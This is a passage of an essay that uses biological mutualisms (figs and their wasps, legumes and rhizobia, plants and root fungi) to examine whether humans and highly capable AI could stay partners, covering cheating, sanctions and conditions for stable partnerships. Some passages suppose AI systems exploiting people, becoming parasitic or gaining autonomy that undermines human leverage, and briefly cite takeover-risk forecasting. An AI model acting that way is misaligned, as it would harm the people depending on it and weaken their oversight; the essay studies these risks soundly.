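# Biological mutualism and endosymbiosis as models for human–AI partnership

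## What does it mean to compare humans and AI to partners in nature?

Mutualism is a relationship between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. Flowering plants feed the insects that carry their pollen. Bacteria in the roots of peas and beans supply the plant with usable nitrogen and live on its sugar. Some of these relationships have lasted tens or hundreds of millions of years. Others broke down because one partner became a parasite or stopped needing the other. In a few cases, one partner became part of the other. For example, the mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own.

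Writers have compared people and machines to partners in nature since the nineteenth century. AI researchers now use the comparison to ask whether people and AI could remain partners, with people still better off for the relationship, if AI becomes far more capable than people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutual need alone will not secure such a partnership. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) starts from what AI systems need from people, such as data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and proposes a "conditional mutualism" that depends on governance to keep either side from exploiting the other. Both papers borrow their terms from biology, which defines them more narrowly than everyday talk of partnership would suggest.

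### The fig tree and its wasp

A fig is a hollow ball with tiny flowers on its inner wall. When the female flowers are ready for pollen, the fig gives off a scent that attracts a particular kind of wasp. The female wasp pushes in through a narrow opening and loses its wings and most of its antennae on the way. Inside, it lays eggs in some of the flowers and smears others with pollen from the fig where it hatched. A few weeks later, the pollinated flowers have produced seeds and those with eggs have produced wasps. The wingless males mate, dig an exit for the females and die. *Local ecological factors, not interference competition, drive the foundress number* describes this cycle and gives its estimated age as about 75 million years. Once they leave, the young females have only a few days to find another fig at the right stage, according to *Genomes of Wiebesia Fig Wasps Reveal the Adaptation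 and Codiversification*.

Biologists judge how well each side does by its fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. The wasp's fitness is measured by the daughters that reach another fig and breed there, and the tree's by its seeds, including those its pollen fathers on other trees. The tree therefore gains both from the wasp that arrives and from the young wasps that carry its pollen away. The relationship is a mutualism because both sides do better than they would alone. If one side gained while the other did worse than it would alone, the relationship would be parasitism.

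The fig tree is the host, the larger partner in a close association, and the wasp is the symbiont, the smaller partner that lives in or on it. Symbiosis means any such close association, including harmful ones. A partnership is obligate for a partner that cannot live or reproduce without it and facultative for one that can. The partnership between figs and wasps is obligate for both. *Field sampling of fig pollinator wasps across host species* notes that the roughly 850 species of fig tree rely completely on the wasps for pollination, and that the wasps can breed only inside figs. A honeybee that visits dozens of kinds of flower has a facultative partnership with each.

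Even an obligate partner may be able to depend on more than one species. Fig trees need fig wasps to pollinate them, and biologists long believed that each species of fig had exactly one species of wasp. *Asymmetric sharing of pollinator fig wasps between two sympatric dioecious fig trees* attributes part of that belief to limited sampling, since researchers had often collected wasps at only one or a few places. Researchers increasingly find that widespread figs have two or more pollinator species, though usually only one in any given location. A fig species may therefore be able to survive without one particular species of wasp.

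How a symbiont gets from one host to the next also matters. Fig wasps move horizontally, meaning that daughters leave the tree where they hatched and enter another, which need not be related to the first. Fig trees do not pass wasps to their offspring through seeds. Mitochondria are transmitted vertically, from host parent to host offspring. A vertically transmitted symbiont's lineage continues only if its host reproduces, whereas a wasp can leave behind a tree in poor condition as long as it has found enough flowers for its eggs.

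### Cheating, and what falls short of it

The tree and the wasp share some interests but not all, because a flower that holds a larva cannot also produce a seed. Judith Bronstein, an ecologist who helped to shape the modern study of mutualism, liked to describe it as "mutual exploitation", in which each side takes what it can and still gets more than it loses. Seen this way, either side can easily be suspected of cheating, and ecologists often suspected it, with little agreement on what "cheating" meant.

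In 2015 Emily Jones, Maren Friesen and colleagues proposed a definition of cheating in the journal *Ecology Letters*. Friesen told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news service, that a behaviour counts as cheating only if it raises one partner's fitness above the average for its population and lowers the other partner's fitness below the average for that partner's own population.

An organism cheats only if it does better than its peers by making its partner do worse than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average wasp leaves 100 daughters, the average fig with a wasp in it sets 300 seeds, and a fig without a wasp sets none. A wasp that arrives with hardly any pollen and leaves 80 daughters and 150 seeds is a poor partner, but it has not cheated, because it gained nothing by it. A wasp that leaves 130 daughters in a fig that still sets 300 seeds has not cheated either, because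 the tree is no worse off than its neighbours. A wasp that leaves 130 daughters and only 200 seeds has cheated. Yet even this fig set 200 more seeds than it would have with no wasp, so the cheat is still, on balance, a mutualist. A parasite would have left the fig worse off than if it had been alone.

A relationship can therefore burden one partner, or be very unequal, without any cheating. Jones pointed out that the word "cheating" suggests unfairness, and that fairness is very hard to judge when two species trade different things. It is hard to say, for example, how many larvae a load of pollen is worth. The team reviewed dozens of studies and found many low-quality partners but very little evidence of cheating, mostly because earlier researchers had measured only one side of the exchange. Friesen added that cheating may still be widespread, even though the studies had not shown it.

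If an AI system, or the company behind it, captured nine tenths of the gains from working with people, the split would be lopsided, but people would still be better off than without it. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite* (2025) raises a different worry, that a chatbot might feed on the information available to it while its users lose the ability to work well without it. Losing that ability moves a person from a facultative relationship towards an obligate one. The fig tree has been in an obligate relationship for some 75 million years without being a victim of parasitism. Whether the chatbot is a parasite depends on whether its users end up worse off than if it had never existed.

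However, dependence can make the baseline misleading. A tree that cannot produce seeds without wasps does better with almost any wasp than with none, so almost any treatment of a wholly dependent partner would count as mutualism. If people came to rely on AI that heavily, nearly any arrangement would look good compared with switching the AI off. Mohseni avoids this by fixing the human baseline at how well people did before AI. He also replaces fitness with payoff, a measure of how far each side gets what it acts as if it wants, because the number of descendants is a poor measure of how well people are doing.

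### Butler's machines and Licklider's computers

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early discussion of dependence between people and machines. Three of its chapters, called "The Book of the Machines", pose as a translation of the treatise that led an imaginary country to destroy its machinery. The fictional writer answers the objection that machines can never count as living things because they do not reproduce. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and he suggests that people might help machines reproduce as the bee helps clover. He also wonders whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid", and estimates that people stripped of all their machines, and of the knowledge to make new ones, would be extinct in six weeks.

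The treatise considers the comforting reply that machines will treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they will go on needing people to feed, repair and breed them, and that human happiness is therefore safe for as long as people remain useful to the machines. Butler's author rejects this with horror on grounds of dignity, because he cannot bear the thought that anything should surpass his own race. He does not dispute that the machines would go on needing people, a premise that Mohseni and others now question. A rival writer in the novel answers that machines are only extra limbs of the human body, which resembles the later proposal that humans and AI may merge.

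Ninety years later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider revived the comparison in a hopeful form. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) opens with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither able to live without the other, and looks forward to an equally close coupling of human brains and computers. Part of his evidence was a log of his own working hours from 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the log suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

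Licklider took the interdependence of the fig and its wasp as his model, but the partnership he described is looser, and he did not claim it would be permanent. The tree and the wasp each lack something they need to reproduce, and neither has found a substitute. Licklider's partners merely have different skills, and he expected the difference to fade. He was willing to concede that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, after a "fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

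### Possibility, mechanism and frequency

Butler and Licklider mostly used biology to make an idea vivid. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from it has to decide what kind. A biological case can show that an outcome is possible, or supply a mechanism that might also work elsewhere. A large collection of cases can show how often an outcome occurs, and one might try to forecast from that frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) draws a related line between analogies that make a hypothesis worth investigating and analogies that are supposed to give it a probability.

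Comparisons with nature need the least evidence when they are used only to show that something is possible. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, so anyone who believes that no partnership between very unequal parties can last has to explain the mitochondrion. But a single case reveals very little about how likely such partnerships are to last, and it doesn't show whether people would want one on similar terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a similar problem with the well-known argument that engineers should be able to build intelligence because evolution produced it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose analysis the review summarises, observed that anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve must already live on a planet where it did. They would observe this whether intelligence evolves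 on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument survived, partly because octopuses, crows and elephants evolved related abilities, and those cases do not suffer from the same bias. Mutualisms are subject to a similar selection bias, because the ones biologists can observe today are those that have not yet failed.

To apply a biological mechanism to human–AI partnership, one has to know why it works and check that the new setting has the conditions it depends on. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the features two cases share and the feature one hopes to transfer. The philosopher Paul Bartha adds that there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that removes something the explanation relies on. Overall resemblance is a bad guide, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Microbes live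 in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, but the warmer, ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold hinders life.

The relationship between figs and wasps can be instructive even if an AI system differs from a wasp in most respects. Some fig trees drop figs that received no pollen, which kills the wasp larvae inside. Whether people could do something comparable with AI depends on whether they can tell a cooperative AI from an uncooperative one, whether they hold anything it needs, and whether they can withhold it without too much harm to themselves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses biology in this way. It models lines of AI systems that spread or die out according to how people respond to them, and identifies conditions that can undermine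 the mutualism, including growing AI autonomy and less well-targeted human responses.

The biological record is least reliable as a source of probabilities, although this is its most tempting use. Suppose someone counted how many mutualisms had turned parasitic and used the proportion as the chance that AI will do the same. The count would need clear units, but figs and their wasps could be counted as one mutualism, with one origin, or as some 850. It would need a fair sample, because patchy collecting can easily create a false pattern, as it did with the old belief in one wasp species per fig species. It would also need a stable definition, which studies of cheating lacked. Most importantly, it would need a reason to treat humans and AI as another case from the same population, even though humans design AI and could retrain it within a week, while fig trees have no such control over their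 wasps.

Forecasters acknowledge this last difficulty. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes, or sets of past cases that might give a starting probability, for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, but conceded that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), which uses the survival records of species to question the value of general intelligence, calls its own evolutionary argument suggestive rather than conclusive. This is partly because humans can pass on knowledge about dangers through culture, which might help them avoid destroying themselves, although culture also spreads dangerous technology faster. The frequency with which partnerships in nature collapse cannot support a percentage for AI, but it can still correct someone who assumes that partnerships always collapse or hardly ever do.

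Biology is most useful here for the mechanisms it describes, provided that someone checks whether each one applies to people and AI. What kept partners such as the fig and its wasp from ruining each other for so long, and could people provide the same safeguards in their dealings with AI?

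## What stops biological partners from exploiting each other?

A soybean plant houses bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on its roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, a process called nitrogen fixation, and the plant feeds them carbon from photosynthesis. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise spend on its own growth, and much of the benefit goes to competing bacteria. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains that legumes pick up their rhizobia from the soil, usually several strains at a time. A strain that fixed no nitrogen could therefore live on a plant that the other strains kept healthy. If nothing prevented this, natural selection would favour bacteria that fixed less and less nitrogen, until the plant was feeding bacteria that fixed none.

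Exploitation threatens any partnership in which helping requires a sacrifice and others can share the reward. Biologists have described four mechanisms that can prevent it. In 1991 James Bull and William Rice distinguished partner-fidelity feedback, in which two organisms stay together long enough for help to return to the helper, from partner choice, in which an organism favors the better of several potential partners. In 2004 Joel Sachs and colleagues included both in a broader scheme, along with by-product benefits, which the helper provides without any sacrifice. The fourth mechanism is sanctions, in which one organism imposes losses on a partner that fails to cooperate. Sanctions are closely related to partner choice, and some biologists count them as a form of it.

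### Help that costs nothing

A by-product benefit arises when one organism does something for its own benefit and another happens to gain. The helper has no reason to stop, because the act benefits it overall, whatever the partner does in return. Johnson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis*, note that many mutualisms began this way.

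The oldest lineages of fig tree still rely on passive pollination, in which male flowers shed so much pollen that young wasps can hardly leave the fig without carrying some. *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (Jandér and Herre, 2010) compares this with the active pollination found in more recent lineages, where the wasp gathers pollen with its front legs, stores it in pockets on its body and places it on the flowers of the next fig. Active pollination lets the tree produce much less pollen. Passively pollinated figs can produce as many as 44,000 pollen grains per ovule, and actively pollinated figs generally produce a fifth to a tenth as many per ovule as passive species do. But active pollination depends on work that the wasp can leave undone. Jandér and Herre caught 2,151 wasps of two passively pollinating species near the Panama Canal and found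 pollen on every one. In all four actively pollinating species they examined, some wasps carried none.

By-product benefits also do nothing to restrain a partner's other behaviour. In southern Arizona, the hawkmoth *Manduca sexta* pollinates *Datura* flowers as it drinks their nectar, but it also lays eggs on the plants, and a single caterpillar can strip one bare. Johnson and colleagues modelled how a leaf-eating insect like this could come to benefit the plant overall. In the model, this happened under a wider range of conditions when the caterpillars could also eat another plant species, which took some of the damage. A second source of nectar for the adults had the opposite effect, because better-fed moths laid more eggs on *Datura*.

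### Sharing a future

Partner-fidelity feedback can sustain help even when giving it uses the helper's resources. Suppose a fungus on a plant's roots supplies extra phosphorus. The plant grows larger, makes more sugar and passes more of it to the fungus, which also grows. Neither organism has to detect or respond to a cheat, because a fungus that gives less ends up attached to a smaller plant. This works only if the two stay together long enough for the fungus to benefit, and if the benefit goes to the fungus that supplied the phosphorus. *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species* points out that the second condition fails when several fungi share a plant, because one can live on sugar made possible by the others' phosphorus.

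Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) question the usual assumption that cheating always threatens a mutualism unless some extra mechanism stops it. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, they simulated plants and fungi that trade resources and evolve, leaving out partner choice. Feedback between the two partners' fitness was enough to produce lasting mutualism in the model, though it also produced extinction and periods of parasitism. The result shows that a mutualism can last without partner choice, but not how often this happens in nature.

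Vertical transmission ties partners together more closely than living side by side does, because the symbiont's line ends if its host leaves no offspring. Symbionts should therefore become more helpful when transmission is vertical and more harmful when they can spread horizontally to new hosts, a prediction biologists can test in the laboratory.

Bull, Ian Molineux and Rice tested this prediction in 1991 with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They used a type that leaves its host alive and passes to both daughter cells when the host divides. They gave it a gene for antibiotic resistance, so bacteria growing in the antibiotic needed the phage. When the phage could spread only through the division of infected cells, the variants that slowed their hosts least became the most common. They lost that advantage when the phage could spread by infection. In 2006 Sachs and Thomas Wilcox ran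 a similar test on jellyfish and the algae that live in their tissues. Algae that the researchers moved between unrelated jellyfish evolved towards parasitism, multiplying and leaving their hosts faster, while the jellyfish grew and reproduced less. Algae that passed from parent to offspring stayed cooperative. Both experiments support the prediction, but it does not explain why the partnership survives in the sea, where jellyfish mostly acquire their algae from the water.

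Later results fit less well. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* with phage M13 in small wells, where infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones. They made daily transfers to fresh wells for 20 days, with 18 separate populations in each of four treatments. One treatment received no new hosts, so the phage spread almost entirely by inheritance. In two others, fresh uninfected bacteria made up about 1 per cent or about 50 per cent of each new culture. In the fourth, the researchers transferred only the phage and supplied entirely fresh bacteria every day, so all transmission from one day to the next was horizontal.

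The phage that had to find new hosts every day did not measurably change in its effect on the bacteria, although it was expected to become the most harmful. Phage production stopped in 15 of the 18 populations where the phage depended on inheritance and was expected to become the most helpful. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that this loss was due to chance. A newly infected cell contains 30 to 50 copies of the phage's DNA, but its descendants contain only 5 to 15, and occasionally a daughter cell receives none. In their simulations, even a helpful phage could die out this way if it could not reinfect the cells that lost it. Phage production had also disappeared under vertical transmission in the earlier phage experiments.

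Infected bacteria grew significantly faster than their infected ancestors only in the treatment with 1 per cent new hosts, which suggests that a little horizontal transmission may help a mutualism evolve. This evidence is weak because the three treatments in which the bacteria could evolve did not differ significantly from one another. Shapiro and colleagues had a firmer finding when they put the evolved phage from those three treatments into the original strain of bacteria, which then reached a lower density than with no phage. The bacteria that had evolved alongside the phage could tolerate traits that harmed the original strain.

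Vertical transmission ties the partners' success together, but it does not guarantee that both gain. The single-celled pond organism *Paramecium bursaria* passes green algae to its offspring when it divides. The algae supply it with sugar in return for nitrogen. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues report in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) that free-living algae grow faster than those inside the host at every light level tested. The host controls how many algae it carries so that it gets the most sugar for the nitrogen it gives up, and it digests or expels algae that stop photosynthesising.

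Sørensen and colleagues also discuss Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann's model of how such an arrangement could arise. An alga outside the host has to use resources to avoid capture. If this takes enough resources, the alga does better inside, and evolution can then favour vertical transmission in both partners. The alga would still have done best if the host had never existed, but Sørensen and colleagues call the outcome a mutualism because they compare life inside the host with life outside it in a world that contains hosts.

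Many stable partnerships lack vertical transmission. Legumes take their rhizobia from the soil, and the bobtail squid takes its glowing bacteria from the sea. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that shared reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mutualism to last.

### Choosing among partners

An organism that meets several possible partners may be able to choose only the good ones. This is called partner choice, and it requires that the organism have real alternatives, be able to tell good partners from bad, and gain more from a better partner than it loses by searching or switching. Bull and Rice used the term for a choice made once, before any exploitation could begin. Many biologists now also apply it to an organism that already has several partners and gives more resources to the better ones.

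Choosing a partner in advance is hard, because its traits at that stage may reveal little about how it will behave later. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* describes the exchange of chemical signals after which peas admit only a narrow group of rhizobia. These signals establish that the bacteria are compatible with the plant, but not that they will fix much nitrogen, and legumes cannot consistently keep out strains that fix none. A legume can distinguish between good and poor strains much better once nitrogen fixation is under way.

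The best-known evidence that organisms favour better partners comes from plants and their root fungi. About 70 per cent of plant species live with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow inside the roots and out into the surrounding soil. According to *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, plants give the fungi 6 per cent of their carbon on average and can get up to 80 per cent of their phosphorus from them. Each plant and each fungus has several partners.

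In 2011 the evolutionary biologist Toby Kiers and her colleagues tested whether plants and fungi favoured partners that gave more. According to MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, they grew *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, with three closely related fungi, one of which shared phosphorus more readily than the others. They supplied the plants with carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon and later measured how much of that carbon had reached each fungus's RNA. The fungus that shared phosphorus more readily had received more carbon than the other two.

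That result did not show whether the plants were responding to phosphorus or simply favoured one species. The team therefore grew roots and fungi in dishes with three compartments. In some dishes, one root could reach two patches of the same fungus, only one of which had phosphorus. In others, one fungus could reach two roots, only one of which had sugar. Roots sent more carbon to the patch of the cooperative fungus that had phosphorus, and fungi sent more phosphorus to the root that had sugar. Roots did not send extra carbon to the less cooperative fungus when it had phosphorus. That fungus had stored more of its phosphorus in long chains that the plant could not use.

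Plants and fungi both have other partners, so either can shift its trade elsewhere. Discover's *The world's biggest market, and it's underground* contrasts this with rhizobia, which cannot retaliate when a plant cuts them off.

Later work casts doubt on whether root fungi and plants generally deal with each other this way. Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024), in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi*, reviewed 13 papers in which two or more fungi shared a plant. The plant sent more carbon to the better fungus in eight trials and did not in seven. In three other trials the fungi did not differ in what they delivered, and four gave no clear answer.

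Even the eight favourable trials have another possible explanation. A plant short of nitrogen or phosphorus often makes more sugar than it can use for growth, and the surplus may flow to whatever draws it fastest. A large, active fungus draws more sugar and also delivers more phosphorus, so the two amounts would rise together even if the plant rewarded nothing. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring all the carbon each fungus used, which none of the studies did. Bunn and colleagues then looked at plants grown in shade, where carbon is scarce. A fungus that took sugar these plants needed should have stunted them, but across the pooled experiments, shaded plants with fungi grew more than those without. They also found no report of a plant's sugar transporters responding directly to the nutrients a fungus delivers.

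Lekberg, Jansa and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon and phosphorus exchange rates in arbuscular mycorrhizas depend on environmental context*, found that in the field, blanketflower, a prairie wildflower, received more phosphorus for its carbon where the soil contained more phosphorus, but the grasses growing beside it did not. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, accept that the 2011 experiments showed plants and fungi adjusting what they gave. They argue that to demonstrate a sanction, researchers must also measure what a fungus contributes, show that the plant treats it worse for contributing less, and show that the fungus then grows or reproduces less. One fungus can feed through many separate contact points, so losing one may hardly affect it.

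Competition may lead a fungus to provide more nutrients even where the plant does not reward better suppliers. In three of the studies that Bunn and colleagues reviewed, a fungus delivered more nutrients when it shared the roots with a better supplier than when it colonized them alone.

### When does cheating pay?

Jandér and Herre (2016) observe that biologists often find sanctions where the other safeguards are weak: several symbionts share a host, symbionts spread horizontally, or the partners do not stay together for long. Whether sanctions work in such a setting depends on a simple comparison. Let *c* be what a cheat saves by not helping, *p* the chance that its partner detects the failure and responds, and *L* the loss that the response inflicts. Cheating pays when

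*c* > *p* × *L*

A hypothetical wasp would normally leave 100 daughters and could leave 110 by skipping pollination, but it loses 60 if the tree responds. If the tree responds half the time, the expected loss is 30 daughters, three times the gain, so cheaters leave fewer daughters than pollinators. If the tree responds one time in ten, the expected loss is 6 and cheaters leave more. The gain and expected loss are equal when the tree responds one time in six. Wasps don't calculate this, but when cheaters leave more descendants, cheating spreads if daughters inherit the habit.

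A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection only to a point, because a wasp cannot lose more offspring than it would have had. Even if the penalty killed all 110 of a cheat's offspring, the tree would have to impose it at least one time in eleven to deter cheating. Mistakes also weaken the deterrent. If the tree penalises honest wasps with probability *q*, they lose *q* × *L* on average, and a wasp gains by cheating when *c* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*. If the tree dropped half its figs at random, *p* would equal *q* and the penalty would not deter cheating.

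### Soybeans and figs

In 2003 Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested sanctions by making an ordinary strain of bacteria stop fixing nitrogen, rather than comparing a good strain with a bad one, which might differ in other ways. They replaced the air around soybean nodules with argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which cut fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a plant's root system and to single nodules, and gave others ordinary air for comparison.

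The idle bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, although the energy they saved should have let them multiply faster if the plants had done nothing. Nodules that fixed nitrogen grew heavier when they shared a plant with idle ones, and bacteria from working nodules also survived better over five months in sand. The plants seem to have restricted the idle nodules' oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, less oxygen could pass into these nodules, and less was present inside. Cutting their sugar would have raised the oxygen level inside, because underfed bacteria use less oxygen. Kiers and colleagues also considered whether the bacteria had run short of nitrogen themselves, but calculated that the small amount still available would have let them quadruple in number over the ten days of the single-nodule test.

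Real bacteria may fix some nitrogen, but less than they could. Kiers (2006) therefore set fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 per cent of its potential and found that the bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia* that if a host penalised only bacteria that fixed no nitrogen, strains that fixed slightly less than they could would be able to gain ground. Adding nitrate, an alternative source of nitrogen for the plants, made the sanctions more severe.

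One possible reason poor strains persist is that they share nodules with better ones. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that genetic fingerprinting found mixed nodules to be common in wild annual lupines. The soybean experiments, however, used nodules containing a single strain, which *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* describes as the usual case. When a plant cuts off oxygen to a whole mixed nodule, it harms the good strain along with the bad. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) point out more generally that sanctions work best when they can target individuals, and that a cheat may otherwise benefit from its neighbours' efforts.

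Jandér and Herre's 2010 experiments tested whether six fig species detect wasps that bring no pollen. The researchers removed the male flowers from nearly ripe figs before the young females had emerged, so that the females came out without pollen. They then let one wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig on a branch wrapped in mesh. The two passively pollinated species treated both kinds of wasp alike. All four actively pollinated species dropped more of the figs that had received no pollen, killing the larvae, or produced fewer wasps in those they kept. In *Ficus citrifolia*, only 2.8 per cent as many unpollinated figs as pollinated ones ripened, and those yielded about a twentieth of the usual number of wasps. In *Ficus popenoei*, a wasp without pollen still had about two thirds of the normal number of offspring.

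The team also counted how often a wasp was alone in a fig. If a tree responds to a fig as a whole, a wasp without pollen avoids the loss whenever another wasp has pollinated the same fig. On that assumption, the share of wasps that are alone can be used as an estimate of *p*, and multiplying it by the measured loss gives the saving above which cheating would benefit a wasp.

| Fig species | Loss to a pollen-free wasp on its own | Wasps alone in a fig | Expected loss | Wild wasps without pollen |
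|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 99.9% | 52% | 52% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 56% | 71% | 40% | 1.0% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | 84% | 24% | 20% | 0.3% |
| *F. popenoei* | 33% | 7% | 2% | 5.0% |

In *F. popenoei*, a wasp would gain overall by skipping pollination if doing so raised its number of offspring by little more than 2 per cent. Actively pollinating wasps spend 2 to 5 per cent of their time inside a fig depositing pollen. Time is not equivalent to offspring, but the comparison makes it less surprising that pollen-free wasps are most common in this species. The other three species fit less well. Across all four, the share of pollen-free wasps fell almost exactly in line with the rise in measured loss, but its relation to the share of wasps alone in a fig was weak and not statistically significant. Trees may be able to penalise individual flowers as well as whole figs, in which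 case sharing a fig would protect a cheat less than is assumed in the table. Four species are too few to establish whether this is so.

Jandér and Herre call the pollen-free wasps cheaters, but it is unclear whether those wasps gain anything from travelling without pollen. If they do not, they are just poor partners. It is also unknown whether daughters inherit the trait. A wasp enters one fig, lays its eggs and dies, so it cannot learn from a sanction. The tree can therefore change the behaviour of later wasps only if the trait is inherited. When partners meet repeatedly, punishment can change an individual's behaviour. For example, reef fish that punish a cleaner fish for cheating get better service from it afterwards.

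### Punishment or cutting losses?

A tree that drops a seedless fig may be discarding one not worth ripening rather than punishing the wasp. In 2010 Glen Weyl, Megan Frederickson, Douglas Yu and Naomi Pierce argued that biologists had been too quick to interpret such responses as punishment. Drawing on the economics of employment contracts, they reserved the term "host sanctions" for punishment that puts the host at some disadvantage and that evolved because it deters symbionts from cheating. In partner-fidelity feedback, by contrast, the host does what is best for itself and a poor partner suffers as a result. Their model suggested that host sanctions were unlikely to evolve from scratch. They also found that feedback better fit the published data on legumes and on yuccas, whose moths both pollinate them and eat their seeds.

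Much of the evidence from figs supports the same conclusion. Plants generally drop unpollinated flowers, and Jandér and Herre think the figs' response is probably a modified form of this. Jandér (2016) extends the idea to many other mutualisms, in which hosts have adapted existing ways of diverting resources from unproductive tissue. The effect of nitrate on soybeans is also consistent with this idea, since a plant with another source of nitrogen loses less by withdrawing resources from a weak nodule.

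Other findings suggest that some plants do more than withdraw support. Kiers and colleagues noted that soybean nodules normally let in more oxygen when soil nitrogen is scarce. Idle nodules let in less, which looks like a response to the bacteria's failure rather than to nitrogen shortage in general. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* compared normal nodules with three kinds that researchers had impaired. Some held bacteria with a broken fixation gene, some were kept in argon, and some belonged to plants given heavy doses of nitrogen fertiliser. In the impaired nodules, proteins typical of the partnership became scarcer and markers of the plant's defences against infection became active, which resembles an attack. Yet the fertiliser also led to changes typical of sanctioning, even though it altered the soil and not the bacteria. One would expect this if the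 plant were shedding something it no longer needed.

Similar caution applies to root fungi. Korai and colleagues describe mutant plants that cannot take up phosphorus properly from their fungi and that break down the contact points too early. The early breakdown stops if the plant is also starved of nitrogen, so the plant's overall nutrition matters as well as the phosphorus from the fungus. This makes it hard to read the breakdown simply as punishment for failing to deliver phosphorus.

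The dispute is partly about words. The broader definition of a sanction, any loss imposed on a partner that fails to cooperate, covers both kinds of response, and both enter the inequality in the same way. A bacterium that loses half its descendants is equally badly off whether the plant is punishing it or saving resources. The responses differ in when they can be relied on. Cutting losses benefits the host immediately, so it needs no further explanation, but it stops when a bad partner is still worth keeping. It can also fall on a good partner whose service the host no longer needs. Punishment that sets the host back could continue even when a bad partner is worth keeping, provided that the host gains something in return. The host also needs enough resources to punish. In one of Steven Frank's models of policing, which Sørensen and colleagues review, well-supplied individuals doubled their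 investment in policing while poorly supplied ones invested nothing.

The origin of sanctions also affects whether a new partnership can have them. A mechanism that evolves in response to cheating comes too late to protect the partnership in which the cheating first appears, but a host that already drops unproductive tissue has some protection from the start. Sørensen and colleagues accept that such existing protection is possible but doubt that it accounts for most new symbioses, many of which they think began with one side exploiting the other.

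### The conditions for a stable partnership

No partnership needs all of the following conditions. A by-product benefit can last without monitoring, and partners with a closely shared future can cooperate without a choice of partners. But a partnership that lacks one safeguard needs conditions that support another.

1. **Low cost of helping.** The partner would provide the benefit anyway, or gives up little by providing it.
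2. **A shared future.** The partners stay together long enough for help to return to the helper, and neither can do as well by exploiting the other and moving on.
3. **Returns that reach the helper.** Rivals that contribute nothing cannot take most of the reward.
4. **Alternatives.** Another partner is available, and switching costs less than staying with a bad one.
5. **Detection.** One party can judge what the other actually delivers, individual by individual, and rarely mistakes a good partner for a bad one.
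6. **Leverage.** It controls something the other needs and cannot easily obtain elsewhere.
7. **A response it can afford.** Withholding that resource either pays at once or brings a later benefit that covers the cost.
8. **A sufficient penalty.** The extra loss that a cheat can expect is greater than what it saves.
9. **Lasting consequences.** Penalties change later behaviour, either because the penalised partner learns or because its kind leaves fewer descendants.
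10. **Early protection.** Some safeguard is already working before exploitation can do serious damage.

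## How do mutualisms end, and how often do they turn parasitic?

In 2006 Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can end. One partner can turn parasitic, one partner can abandon the relationship because it can now manage without the other, or one or both partners can go extinct.

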